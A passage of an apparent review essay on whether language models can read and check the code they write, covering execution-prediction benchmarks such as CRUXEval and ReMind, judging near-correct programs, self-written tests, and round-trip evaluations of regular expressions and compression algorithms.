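In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their data cover 3,951 test instances and 491 concepts. Models recognised their own valid examples of a concept with 94% agreement. Agreement was only 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, when they had to write a correct answer with a missing reasoning step and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete.

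In another test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is right, adds "none of the above", and then solves its own question. GPT-5.2 chose the new option about 30% of the time, not clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing, though it had answered the original questions correctly. As with the number puzzles, this doesn't show whether the model is worse at writing or at solving. GPT-5.2 may have solved the new question badly, or rewritten it badly and left one of the old options correct.

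The scoring also brings back the flaw that Li and colleagues had repaired, because a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score on all ten yes-or-no tests. "Yes" counts as agreement even when the model had to write a bad example, since the question then asks whether the example is invalid. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated consistency from this kind of bias. The 46% result shows that the models didn't always answer "yes", but some may say it more readily than others.

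In their most worrying result, which concerns medicine, more consistent models repeated more mistakes from a collection that doctors had validated, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). Within a single model, however, being more consistent about a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it (p = 0.66). The result therefore comes from comparing at most ten models, which differ in many other ways, and it weakens substantially without the missing-step test. It is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as a check on that answer, though it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

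### Judging a sentence and producing one

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on three tasks in pragmatics, the part of language that depends on context and shared assumptions. Each model had to produce something appropriate as a "speaker" and judge whether something was appropriate as a "listener". Both abilities were scored against correct answers on the same items. They report that many models were much better listeners than speakers, the opposite of what West and colleagues emphasised. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because West and colleagues compared models with people. Much of the listener advantage also disappears after correcting for guessing.

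In the first task, German prompts about politics contained a false assumption, like asking how old the current king of France is. A good speaker rejects the assumption. The listener had to label a reply as accepting it, rejecting it or unclear. Mistral-7B scored 2% as a speaker and 33% as a listener on one dataset, but guessing among the three labels would also score 33%. Correcting for guessing lowers LLaMA-8B's listener score from 44% to 16%, the same as its speaker score. Sieker and Zarrieß tested three models on two datasets, and the listener score was higher in five of the six comparisons. After the correction, it is clearly higher in only one, where GPT-4o scores 45% as a listener and 38% as a speaker.

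The deduction task has the same weakness. Speakers had to fill in a missing colour so that a conclusion followed from some statements, while listeners judged whether a complete conclusion followed. GPT-5 was perfect at both, but no other model scored above 56% as a listener, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% because only 5% of its judgements were in a format the researchers could score.

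The remaining task gives a fairer comparison, because both roles had two options. Speakers chose between two words, such as "the" and "a", and listeners judged a sentence that already contained one of them. (People say "the sun" because there is only one.) Ten of the 14 models did better as listeners. Qwen-3-14B scored 98% as a listener and 42% as a speaker, and GPT-4o scored 92% and 67%. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the most capable models, scored 100% as speakers and only 86% and 82% as listeners.

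Sieker and Zarrieß attribute much of the gap to a default preference for "a". When "the" was correct, many models chose it no more often than chance, yet nearly always judged the finished sentences correctly. When "a" was correct, the gap largely disappeared. This preference may also explain why GPT-4o chose the right word on 64% of the items it judged correctly and on all of those it misjudged, since a model that favours "a" will get the "a" items right whether or not it can judge them. A writing score can therefore reflect a habit that happens to suit the question, and code idioms could easily produce the same effect.

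These studies all require the model to state a judgement, so they also test whether it can follow the format and talk about language. Marklová and colleagues avoided this in the poem experiment described earlier by comparing probabilities instead of answers, but their method can't show the direction of any difference. Asking for a rating instead of asking the model to write shifted the probabilities, but the two sets remained very similar, with average correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B.

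The shift was largest at the start of the poem and shrank as the text went on. This may be because a model asked for a rating predicts that a rating will come next, and adjusts after a few lines of verse. If so, the shift would reflect the kind of text the model was predicting and wouldn't be evidence of a separate way of reading.

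## Predicting what a program will do

A common test of code reading is execution prediction, in which a model gets a program and an input and has to state the output without running anything. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, tested GPT-4 on a function equivalent to this one:

```
def extend(items):
    n = len(items)
    for k in range(1 - n, 0):
        items.append(items[k])
    return items
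```

Suppose the input is `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]`. The list has five items, so `n` is 5 and `k` takes the values -4, -3, -2 and -1. In Python, a negative index counts from the end of a list. Each pass of the loop copies one item to the end, which lengthens the list and changes which item the next index refers to.

| `k` | Item copied | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| -4 | 6 | `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6]` |
| -3 | 3 | `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3]` |
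| -2 | 6 | `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6]` |
| -1 | 6 | `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]` |

GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, appending the last four numbers of the original list. The function would do this if its indexes kept pointing into that original list. The steps involve no difficult arithmetic, so GPT-4 seems to have misread the code.

Input prediction reverses the task by asking for an input that produces a given output. GPT-4 did better at this than at output prediction on another function, which removes any `a`s from the end of a string and then any `e`s. For the input `'xxxxaaee'`, it predicted `'xxxx'`, as if the function removed the `e`s first. The correct output is `'xxxxaa'`, because the string doesn't end in `a` when the function looks for `a`s. But when asked for an input that produces `'xxxxaa'`, GPT-4 correctly proposed `'xxxxaae'`, which works only if the function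 looks for `a`s before it removes the `e`.

### From 2021 to CRUXEval

Language models could barely predict the outputs of programs in 2021. A model with 137 billion parameters got 16% right on short Python functions when given only the code. It got 27% right when given two example inputs with their outputs but no code, and 29% when given both. The model evidently relied more on patterns in the examples than on the program.

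CRUXEval became the standard test. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. Gu and colleagues used Code Llama 34B to write a large pool of functions, then filtered out those that needed heavy arithmetic or took long to run, so that a good programmer could work out the rest in about a minute without writing anything down. GPT-4, the best model at the time, predicted 63% of outputs and 67% of inputs. With chain of thought, it reached 81% and 75%.

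Gu and colleagues also found that some models had improved at writing code without improving at reading it. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B with further training on data of the kind GPT models produce. After this training, the model scored 73.2% on HumanEval, up from 53.7%, but did no better than Code Llama 34B on CRUXEval. Phi-1, a small model trained on similar data, beat most larger models on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval. Among models without such training, those with higher HumanEval scores tended to have higher CRUXEval scores too.

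The extra training may have taught these models to write solutions without teaching them what code does. Or it may have taught them mainly to solve problems like those in HumanEval, in which case their ability to write code improved less than the scores suggest. CRUXEval can't show which explanation is right because its functions are unrelated to the HumanEval problems. A paired test would need to have models read the programs they wrote.

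### Models reading their own programs

*ReMind* comes closest to such a test. It used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, counting o1 twice because it ran at both low and high reasoning effort. All five models wrote solutions to problems from HumanEval and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. The LiveCodeBench problems dated from October 2023 or later, after o1's training data ended. The researchers kept only the 152 HumanEval problems and 328 LiveCodeBench problems that all five models had solved.

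Each model then predicted what its own programs would return for the test inputs, reasoning step by step before answering. A program counted as correctly read only if the model predicted the output of every test correctly. Since every program in the set works, the share a model misread is the conditional failure rate defined earlier. The models also predicted the outputs of each other's programs, and the table gives the average for those.

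| Model | HumanEval, own code | HumanEval, others' code | LiveCodeBench, own code | LiveCodeBench, others' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 52% | 42.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 53% | 48.8% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 82% | 57.3% | 53% |
| o1, low effort | 96.1% | 84% | 61.6% | 54% |
| o1, high effort | 97.4% | 83% | 64.0% | 58% |

The gap between writing and reading programs reached 44.7 points for GPT-4o-mini, which fell that far short of 100% on HumanEval. At high effort, o1 misread only four of its 152 HumanEval programs, but on LiveCodeBench even o1 misread more than a third of the programs it had written.

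Every model predicted the output of its own code more accurately than that of other models' code, on both sets of problems. This shows that the models weren't simply recalling the answers. All five programs for a problem pass the same tests, so their correct outputs are the same. A model recalling the answers from the problem alone would score equally on all five, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own programs and 48.7% on those by o1 at low effort. DeepSeek-V3's programs weren't easy for every model either, since GPT-4o-mini did worse on them than on any others.

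*ReMind* attributes the difference mainly to familiar style. To test this, the researchers had each model rewrite the other models' programs before reading them. On LiveCodeBench, this raised DeepSeek-V3's average on other models' code from 40% to 47%, close to the 49% it scored on its own code. On HumanEval, the average rose only from 53% to 58%, which leaves most of the difference unexplained. But rewriting sometimes changed what a program did, so the test probably understates the effect of style.

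### One wrong answer fails the whole program

LiveCodeBench programs had an average of 14.6 tests each, and one wrong prediction was enough to fail a program. If a model predicts each test correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all $m$ tests right is

$$A=p^{m}$$

With $p=0.96$ and $m=14.6$, $A$ is about 0.55. A model that is right 96% of the time could therefore appear to misread almost half of its own programs.

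o1's score of 64.0% at high effort implies about 97% accuracy per test. HumanEval programs had only 6.9 tests on average, which also affects the comparison between the two sets. GPT-4o-mini's score falls from 55.3% on HumanEval to 42.1% on LiveCodeBench, but its implied accuracy per test rises from about 92% to 94%, so the extra tests alone could explain its lower score. For the other four, the scores in the table fall by 33 to 37 points, but the implied accuracy per test falls by only about 2.5 points.

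These estimates are probably too generous because errors are unlikely to be independent. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* provides data to check this. It tested models on ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval functions and reported both the accuracy per input and the share of functions for which a model got all ten right.

| Model | Right per input | All ten right, if errors were independent | All ten right, measured |
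|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 94% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.6% | 71% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 10% | 56.1% |

All three got more functions entirely right than they would have if their errors were independent, so their errors cluster in certain functions. If errors cluster in *ReMind* too, the true accuracy per test is lower than the formula implies. For o1 at high effort on LiveCodeBench, it could be anywhere from 64%, if o1 got every test wrong in the programs it failed, to 97.5%, if it got just one test wrong in each. *ReMind* doesn't report accuracy per test, but it mentions that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes predicted most of a program's outputs correctly and still failed the program.

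Requiring every test to be right puts prediction at a disadvantage. A model writing a program only has to get the method right, because the computer does the calculating. A model predicting what the program will do has to calculate each output itself, and could make a mistake on any of them. A large gap between writing and prediction on this measure is therefore good evidence that a model can't replace a computer for running code, but weaker evidence that it doesn't know what its code does.

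### Slips and misreadings

A wrong prediction may be a misreading, in which the model applies the wrong rule, or a slip, in which it uses the right rule but gets a step wrong. *ReMind* includes two DeepSeek-V3 traces that seem to show one of each.

In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had written a correct function that counts the numbers greater than 10 whose first and last digits are both odd. Given `[71, -2, -33, 75, 21, 19]`, it answered 4 instead of 3 because it counted -33. A later line in the function drops the minus sign to look at the digits, and DeepSeek-V3 also applied that step to the comparison with 10. This looks like a misreading that would presumably recur with other negative numbers.

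The other function, by GPT-4o-mini, finds the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. DeepSeek-V3 treated 100 as not less than infinity. It later treated -4 as less than -33, a few steps after correctly treating -1 and -2 as greater than -33. An intermittent error like this is more likely to be a slip.

A model that misreads a function should get many of its outputs wrong, so misreadings should produce clustered errors. But slips in calculation also cluster if some functions take much more calculation than others. Errors also depend on the type of output. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examined Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on records of running programs and predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. A token often spans several letters, so an operation on single letters may be easy for a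 model to understand but hard to carry out.

Questions that need no calculation are another way to separate the two. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues, whose output-prediction test appears earlier, also wrote one question about each of 60 functions, asking about its purpose, the role of a variable, or what happens in an unusual case. The table compares accuracy on the simplest and most complex functions.

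| Model | Task | Simplest | Most complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Predict the output | 93.5% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Answer a question | 100% | 75% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Predict the output | 87.0% | 47.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Answer a question | 90% | 60% |

Both models' accuracy fell less on the questions than on the outputs, which suggests that calculation causes part of the drop in output prediction. It probably doesn't cause all of it, since accuracy on the questions also fell. But there were only 20 questions at each level of complexity, and CodeLlama's decline on them was not statistically significant. Some questions may also have been easy because the function's name hinted at the answer. The name `min_candies`, for example, reveals much of the function's purpose, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did better on questions about purpose (95%) than on those about unusual cases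 (80%).

Correctly predicting a program's output doesn't prove that a model traced the program. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces REval, a benchmark in which a model has to predict whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after that line, which line runs next, and what the program outputs. Fifteen models averaged 61.8% on outputs but only 19.4% on the next line.

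One REval function finds the largest prime factor of a number by trying each candidate in a loop. GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34B had to predict which line runs after the one that updates the largest factor found so far. Both predicted the final `return` line, but the program goes back to the start of the loop. A model can make this mistake and still correctly give 5 as the largest prime factor of 15.

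The same pattern appears in newer models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, which compared short and long runs of the same code, also asked for the values of several variables at two points in the long run: in the middle of a loop and just after it ended. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort got 77.0% of the final outputs right, but only 65.5% of the mid-loop questions and 63.5% of the after-loop questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 71.0% to 52.8% and 39.8%. The models may have reached some outputs by recognising the algorithm or working out a formula, without following each step, which can be a good way to read code. However, the questions about variables also required several correct values at once, so shortcuts don't explain the whole drop.

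### Across models and across tasks

If writing and reading code depend on the same ability, models that are good at one should be good at the other. Chen, Li and colleagues found that they generally are. Across models, HumanEval scores had a correlation of 0.772 with average accuracy on the four REval tasks, and of 0.724 with a second measure, which gives credit only when a model's right answers form a logical sequence. For example, a model gets no credit if it predicts the output correctly after getting the next line wrong.

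The two reading measures correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.940. Chen, Li and colleagues infer that models with similar writing ability may differ a lot in reading. That may be true, but the 0.940 is weak support. Both measures come from the same answers, so a model that gets more answers right will tend to do better on both.

*CoCoNUT* (Beger and Dutta, 2025) found almost no connection, on individual tasks, between a model's ability to write a correct program and its ability to trace one. Models had to list a program's line numbers in the order the lines ran. The programs were HumanEval's reference solutions, with 1,083 runs across 161 tasks. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, traced every run correctly for only 47% of the tasks. The stronger models' accuracy dropped sharply on runs longer than about 25 lines.

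Beger and Dutta also compared the tasks that one model, Llama 3.1 70B, failed to write with those it failed to trace. They ranked the tasks once by how many tests the model's solutions failed and once by how closely its traces matched the correct ones. The correlation between the two rankings was between -0.09 and 0.06, depending on the prompt and the set of tests. Of the tasks the model failed to trace, it had also failed to write about 20% with chain of thought and 17% without. It failed to write 19.6% of all tasks, so this is about the overlap we would expect by chance.

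These results are compatible because size and better training can improve both writing and reading without making the same tasks hard for both. Suppose a weak model writes 40% of tasks correctly and reads 30%, while a strong one writes 90% and reads 80%. Writing and reading improve together across the two models. But out of 100 tasks, the strong model fails to write 10 and fails to read 20. If those failures were unrelated, only about two tasks would be in both groups.

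It makes sense that the programs that are hard to write aren't always the ones that are hard to read. A loop that runs a thousand times may take two lines to write and a very long time to trace, while a clever trick can be hard to think of but easy to follow once it's written down. Neither the correlation across models nor the unrelated failures within one model therefore shows whether writing and reading share a mechanism.

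The *CoCoNUT* result is also fairly weak evidence that the failures are unrelated. It comes from one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which traced reference solutions instead of its own code. The model solved about four fifths of the tasks, so most tasks were tied at zero failed tests, leaving little variation for a rank correlation to detect. The same comparison on harder problems, with several attempts at each, would be more informative.

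### How newer models stand

The best recent models make very few errors when predicting the outputs of short functions. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both correctly predicted about 99% of the outputs in the original CRUXEval. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on new inputs, so its score didn't depend on having seen the answers.

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% on the original inputs to 79.6% on the new ones. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to pay attention to data types and possible errors, its accuracy on the original inputs also fell, to 76.2%, which matched its accuracy on the new inputs under the same prompt. The accuracy of GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. GPT-5.2 had probably memorised many of the published answers and recalled them only when the question appeared in its usual form. The researchers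 used each model's default settings, so GPT-5.2 may also have reasoned less than the others.

CRUXEval is even less useful for testing agents, which can run code. According to *Codoku* (2026), an agent using the model GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks, but it could have run the functions instead of reading them.

Models still have difficulty with programs that run longer. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* took most of its 400 cases from programming competitions and allowed no tools. Reasoning raised scores by 33 to 55 points in the three models tested with and without it, but longer runs remained harder. When models using high reasoning effort were compared on shorter and longer Python runs, they got only the shorter run right in 339 comparisons and only the longer run right in 26.

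The hardest cases used a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with 30 inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol answered six of 120 questions about the routine correctly, and every other model setting scored zero. A model could understand this routine quite well and still fail to calculate its exact results.

Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues recommend extra checks on model answers about code with many branches. Results on the competition programs support this less strongly. When the researchers tested each model, source of programs and type of question separately, they did not consistently find more errors on code with more branches. The length of a particular run may be a better sign of likely errors, although it is harder to know in advance.

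Models may also be getting better at reading their own code. The models in *ReMind* (2025) are now old. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models trained both to write programs and to predict their outputs "can reliably perform self-execution", contrary to earlier findings.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if a program would run successfully or stop with an error, and which rule it broke if it stopped. The models did not have to give the program's result. The programs were in a small language resembling C, and the prompt included its grammar and formal rules. One sixth of the programs were valid, and the rest were split equally among five errors, such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it.

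The strongest model, an open 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 98% to 99% on programs adapted from human-written code, which had a median of 19 lines. It still scored 89% to 90% on randomly generated programs with a median of 786 lines. This suggests that models can read much longer programs when they don't have to report every value.

The same model did worse when familiar symbols changed meaning. In one version of the test, the prompt redefined familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction, `*` meant division, and so on. Accuracy on the human-written programs fell to between 71% and 77%, compared with 88% to 98% when unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual ones. The model could evidently learn new symbols from the rules, but had more trouble overriding the standard meanings of familiar ones. Most of the other models, though, did worse with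 the new symbols than with the swapped ones.

Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on patterns learned in training instead of applying the rules they are given. But the drop may come largely from one type of error. Under the swapped rules, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero, but a model that reads `*` as multiplication will get 0 and miss the error. A sixth of the programs contain a division by zero, so missing all of them would lower the score by about 17 points, which is most of the drop on the human-written programs.

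## Checking code and translating it back

Predicting an output tests whether a model can follow one run of a program. A reviewer has the broader job of deciding whether the program does what the user asked for on every input. Models can attempt this directly, by judging the code, or indirectly, by writing tests for it. A third kind of check turns the code or its output into another form and back.

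### Judging programs that are almost right

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, studied wrong programs that look right. They sampled programs from CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder and kept the wrong ones that passed a weak check, which they called counterfeits. The check depended on the source of the problem:

- For HumanEval, the program had to pass at least 10% of the HumanEval+ tests.
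- For LeetCode interview problems, it had to finish in time without crashing.
- For ODEX, a set of short tasks that use Python libraries, it only had to be valid Python of under 500 characters.

For each problem they used five correct programs and five counterfeits, so guessing would score 50%. They dropped problems with too few of either, which removed those that a model almost always or almost never solved.

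One counterfeit was equivalent to this function, which should sort the items at even positions in a list and leave the others where they are:

```
def sort_even(items):
    even = items[::2]
    even.sort()
    odd = items[1::2]
    return [x for pair in zip(even, odd) for x in pair]
```

The function works on any list of even length. For `[1, 2, 3]`, though, `even` is `[1, 3]` and `odd` is `[2]`. `zip` drops the unmatched 3, just as it drops the `g` in the grouping idiom, so the function returns `[1, 2]`. GPT-4 correctly noted that `zip` stops at the shortest list, but still predicted `[1, 2, 3]`, which is what a correct program would return.

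When asked whether programs were correct, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time on HumanEval and ODEX, and GPT-4 about 80%. Correcting for guessing lowers these figures to about 20% and 60%. The three weaker models were much more accurate on correct programs than on counterfeits because they judged code correct too often, a bias GPT-4 didn't have.

A model could read the code correctly and still give the wrong verdict. GPT-4 noticed that one program ignored capital consonants, but assumed the input would be lower case and approved it. Some of the labels are also debatable. One request was to delete every "i" from "it is icy", and the program simply returned "t s cy". Gu and colleagues count the model's approval as a mistake, although the output is correct.

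For execution prediction, they removed the problem description and asked what each program would return. Models did much worse on inputs where a counterfeit returns the wrong answer than on inputs where it returns the right one. Models other than GPT-4 often predicted what a correct program would return, in some cases more often than they predicted the real output. Inputs that break a program may be harder to trace, but a random tracing error would rarely match a correct program's output. The models had probably guessed the program's purpose and answered from that.

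The models could still use function names and comments to guess what the code was meant to do. In one example, a function called `correct_bracketing` began by returning `False` if its input contained a closing bracket. Given `()`, GPT-4 reasoned that this check didn't apply because the closing bracket came after an opening one. That would be sensible in a working bracket checker, but this code made no such exception. *ReMind* could not detect this kind of error because it used only working programs, where guessing the program's purpose leads to the right output.

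In the last test, the model had to repair its own faulty program. It was told that the program had failed some hidden tests, but not which ones, and had to explain the fault and fix it. A model can also "repair" a program by ignoring it and writing a new one, so Gu and colleagues compared the repair rate with the success rate from scratch. In the best case, DeepSeek-Coder 33B on HumanEval, repair did better than starting from scratch on 35 of 81 problems. In every other setting, it did worse on a strong majority of problems. This is weaker evidence about reading code than the judging test, because repair also requires writing, and seeing a wrong program may steer the model towards the same mistake.

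Models were no better at judging programs for problems they found easier to solve. *CoCoNUT* also found that difficulty in writing didn't predict difficulty in reading, but here the scores were so close to chance that any correlation would be hard to detect. Models also did no worse on their own counterfeits than on other models', though this finding doesn't cover GPT-4, which wrote none of the programs. All these models are now old, and GPT-4's lead over the others suggests that the 60% figure was already becoming outdated in 2024.

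### When the explanation, code and tests agree

In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, on 200 problems from the competition site AtCoder. For each problem, the models wrote an explanation of how to solve it, a program, and test cases.

Giving a model its own explanation before it wrote the program barely improved the result, while giving it the official explanation helped much more. A model that misunderstands a problem presumably makes the same mistake in both its explanation and its code.

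The tests had a similar weakness. Models' programs passed the models' own tests more often than the official ones. A wrong program can pass because the tests are too easy or because their expected outputs contain the same mistake. When the model chose only the inputs and an official solution supplied the outputs, the pass rate was up to 5% higher than on the official tests. When the model wrote both, it was up to 40% higher. Shared mistakes could explain much of the difference between the two increases, although a model may also choose simpler inputs when it has to work out the answers itself.

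This could happen with the grouping idiom. Suppose a user asks the model to split a string into threes and keep any leftover letters, but the model overlooks the instruction about leftovers. It explains that incomplete groups are dropped, writes `zip(*[iter(s)]*3)`, and adds a test that passes if `'abcdefg'` gives two groups. The explanation, code and test agree with one another, but all three are wrong because the user wanted to keep the leftover `'g'`.

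Zhang and colleagues also found that different models tend to fail in similar ways. They recorded each wrong program's results as a list, with 1 for a passed test and -1 for a failed one, and compared the lists using cosine similarity. If two programs get different results on $d$ of $n$ tests, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}=\frac{(n-d)-d}{n}=1-\frac{2d}{n}$$

Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, so they got the same result on more than 90% of the tests. Incorrect programs written by people were less alike. But this measure can exaggerate how similar the mistakes are. Two programs that each fail five of 100 tests but share no failures still score 0.8. The number of distinct pass-and-fail patterns is better evidence, and people's programs produced more of them than the models' programs did.

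DeepSeek-V3 judged its own solutions more accurately on the hardest problems, but this may not mean it recognised its mistakes, because most of those solutions were wrong. If only 5 of 100 solutions are right, a model that rejects everything is 95% accurate. We would need a test with equal numbers of right and wrong programs, like the one with counterfeits, to tell whether DeepSeek-V3 was spotting errors. It was also more likely to approve its own solutions than QwQ-32B's.

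A model's tests and explanations can still expose some mistakes in its code, since its programs didn't pass all of its own tests. But agreement between the code and these checks doesn't prove that the code is correct, and neither did high generator-validator consistency. Checks are more useful when they don't come from the model that wrote the code. For example, pooling test cases from several models made them more likely to catch every wrong program.

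### Describing an expression and rebuilding it

A round trip converts something into another form and back, so that the result can be compared with the original. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) did this with logical formulas and regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern that matches certain strings. For example, `1*0` matches `0`, `10`, `110` and so on, because the asterisk means "zero or more of the preceding item".

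Their method, AutoEval, has four steps:

1. A program generates a random expression.
2. The model describes it in English, without copying it.
3. The same model, with its context cleared, writes an expression from the description alone.
4. Software checks whether the two expressions are equivalent.

In the last step, the software converts each regular expression into the smallest machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. Two expressions match the same strings exactly when their machines have the same structure, so the comparison doesn't rely on trying sample strings.

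In one case, a model described `1*0` as one or more 1s followed by exactly one 0. From this description, it wrote `(1*)10`, which requires at least one 1. The original accepts `0` and the new expression rejects it, but they agree on every other string, so a test on a few samples could easily miss the difference. The two machines also differ in structure, because the second needs an extra state to record whether it has read a 1.

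The software checks only whether the original and new expressions match the same strings, so it can detect that this round trip failed but not which step went wrong. To find out, we have to compare the description with both expressions. Let $A$ be the set of strings that the original matches, $D$ the set that fits the description, and $B$ the set that the new expression matches. The description is right if $D=A$, and the new expression is a faithful translation of it if $B=D$.

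| Original | Description, shortened | New expression | String that reveals the error | Error in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1*0` | One or more 1s, then one 0 | `(1*)10` | `0` | Reading |
| `(1*)*0` | Any number of 1s, then one 0, with the whole pattern repeating | `((1*)0)*` | `00` | Reading |
| `1*11*` | Any number of 1s, then one 1, then any number of 1s | `1*1*1*` | The empty string | Writing |
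| `(1)*0` | Any number of whatever comes before the asterisk | `(.*)` | `1` | Description |

In the first two rows, the new expression matches the description, but the description is wrong. In the third row, the description is right, but the new expression also matches the empty string, so the error is in the writing. The last row is harder to classify because the description covers the asterisk but omits 1 and 0. The model may have read the expression correctly and described it badly, since describing it also requires writing, in English.

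The first row is a small but clear example of a model that writes better than it reads. It correctly wrote an expression for "one or more" but misread the one for "zero or more". Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) report in *∀uto∃val*, an earlier version of the work, that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet often made this mistake. The prompts may have contributed, because in the version with worked examples, the instructions for writing define the asterisk, while those for reading only illustrate it.

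A round trip can also succeed when both steps are wrong, if the second error happens to undo the first. Let $p$ be the chance that the description is right, $q$ the chance that the model translates a description correctly, and $h$ the chance that a second mistake restores the original meaning. Karia and colleagues estimate the probability of such a false success as

$$(1-p)(1-q)h$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.8 and $h$ is 0.1, this is 0.4%. But the estimate is only valid if the two mistakes are unrelated, and one model's mistakes may well be related. A model that always took the asterisk to mean "one or more" would describe `1*0` wrongly, then turn its description back into `1*0`. It would pass the round-trip check every time, so the check can miss the errors that a model makes most consistently.

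Success rates fell as expressions grew. On logical formulas with more than 20 operators, except for one very regular type used to tune the prompts, none of the 17 models tested succeeded more than half the time. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also made errors in a smaller test. A round trip usually succeeds only if both steps do, so a model can score low without being poor at either step.

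### Compressing text and restoring it

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) used round trips through computation instead of language. Its benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, uses four lossless compression algorithms, so decoding the compressed text should restore the original exactly.

The simplest is run-length encoding, which replaces each run of identical characters with the character and a count. For `aaabbbcc`, the encoder works like this:

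| Text read so far | Current run | Finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| `aaa` | a, 3 | None |
| `aaab` | b, 1 | (a, 3) |
| `aaabbb` | b, 3 | (a, 3) |
| `aaabbbc` | c, 1 | (a, 3), (b, 3) |
| `aaabbbcc` | c, 2 | (a, 3), (b, 3) |
| End of text | None | (a, 3), (b, 3), (c, 2) |

The decoder writes three `a`s, three `b`s and two `c`s. If a model miscounts the `b`s and records (b, 2), even perfect decoding will give `aaabbcc`.

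The other algorithms are more complicated. LZW replaces repeated sequences with numbers from a dictionary that it builds as it goes. Huffman coding gives common characters shorter bit patterns. Arithmetic coding turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1.

Models had to do four tasks without running any code. In two of them, they encoded text given the encoder's code or decoded it given the decoder's. In the other two, they had to encode given only the decoder's code or decode given only the encoder's. A model passed an item if at least one of five attempts was exactly right.

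QwQ-32B was the best of the 15 models. The table shows its scores when it had the matching function, before and after Maveli and colleagues fine-tuned it on step-by-step records of the algorithms running.

| Algorithm | Encoding, before | Encoding, after | Decoding, before | Decoding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% | 80.0% | 53.2% | 76.5% |
| LZW | 18.0% | 87.5% | 12.6% | 62.5% |
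| Arithmetic | 27.6% | 78.6% | 2.3% | 30.8% |
| Huffman | 0% | 0% | 7.9% | 35.0% |

The abstract describes the improvements as "only modest", which is too weak for a rise from 18.0% to 87.5%. However, the scores after training may be based on very few items, since several match simple fractions such as 11/14 and 4/13. Training didn't help with Huffman encoding, on which all 15 models had scored zero.

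The scoring may partly explain the large gap between encoding and decoding for arithmetic coding. The benchmark accepts a number within about 0.001 of the right one. Each character of the text narrows the range in which the final number can lie, so after the first few characters the rest hardly affect the score. A model could stop early and still pass at encoding, whereas decoding requires the whole text. A standard Python floating-point number also has only 53 bits of precision, too few to identify most texts of several hundred characters. If the benchmark kept such texts for this algorithm, some of its decoding questions were impossible to answer.

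Models sometimes did better when given the opposite function. QwQ-32B scored 66.8% at run-length encoding when it saw only the decoder, compared with 57.6% when it saw the encoder. Maveli and colleagues suggest that the decoder is easier to invert than the encoder is to simulate. The model may instead have recognised a well-known algorithm and encoded the text from memory, without inverting the decoder.

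Self-reflection helped less than training. QwQ-32B criticised and revised its own answers in two rounds. On arithmetic coding, the first round improved its scores and the second added little. Maveli and colleagues conclude that the model can't repair deep errors this way, but their instructions made such repairs difficult. A model usually has to redo a wrong calculation to fix it, yet the critic was not allowed to give the expected value, and the reviser had to provide a final answer without any analysis.

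### Inconsistent representations or accumulated errors

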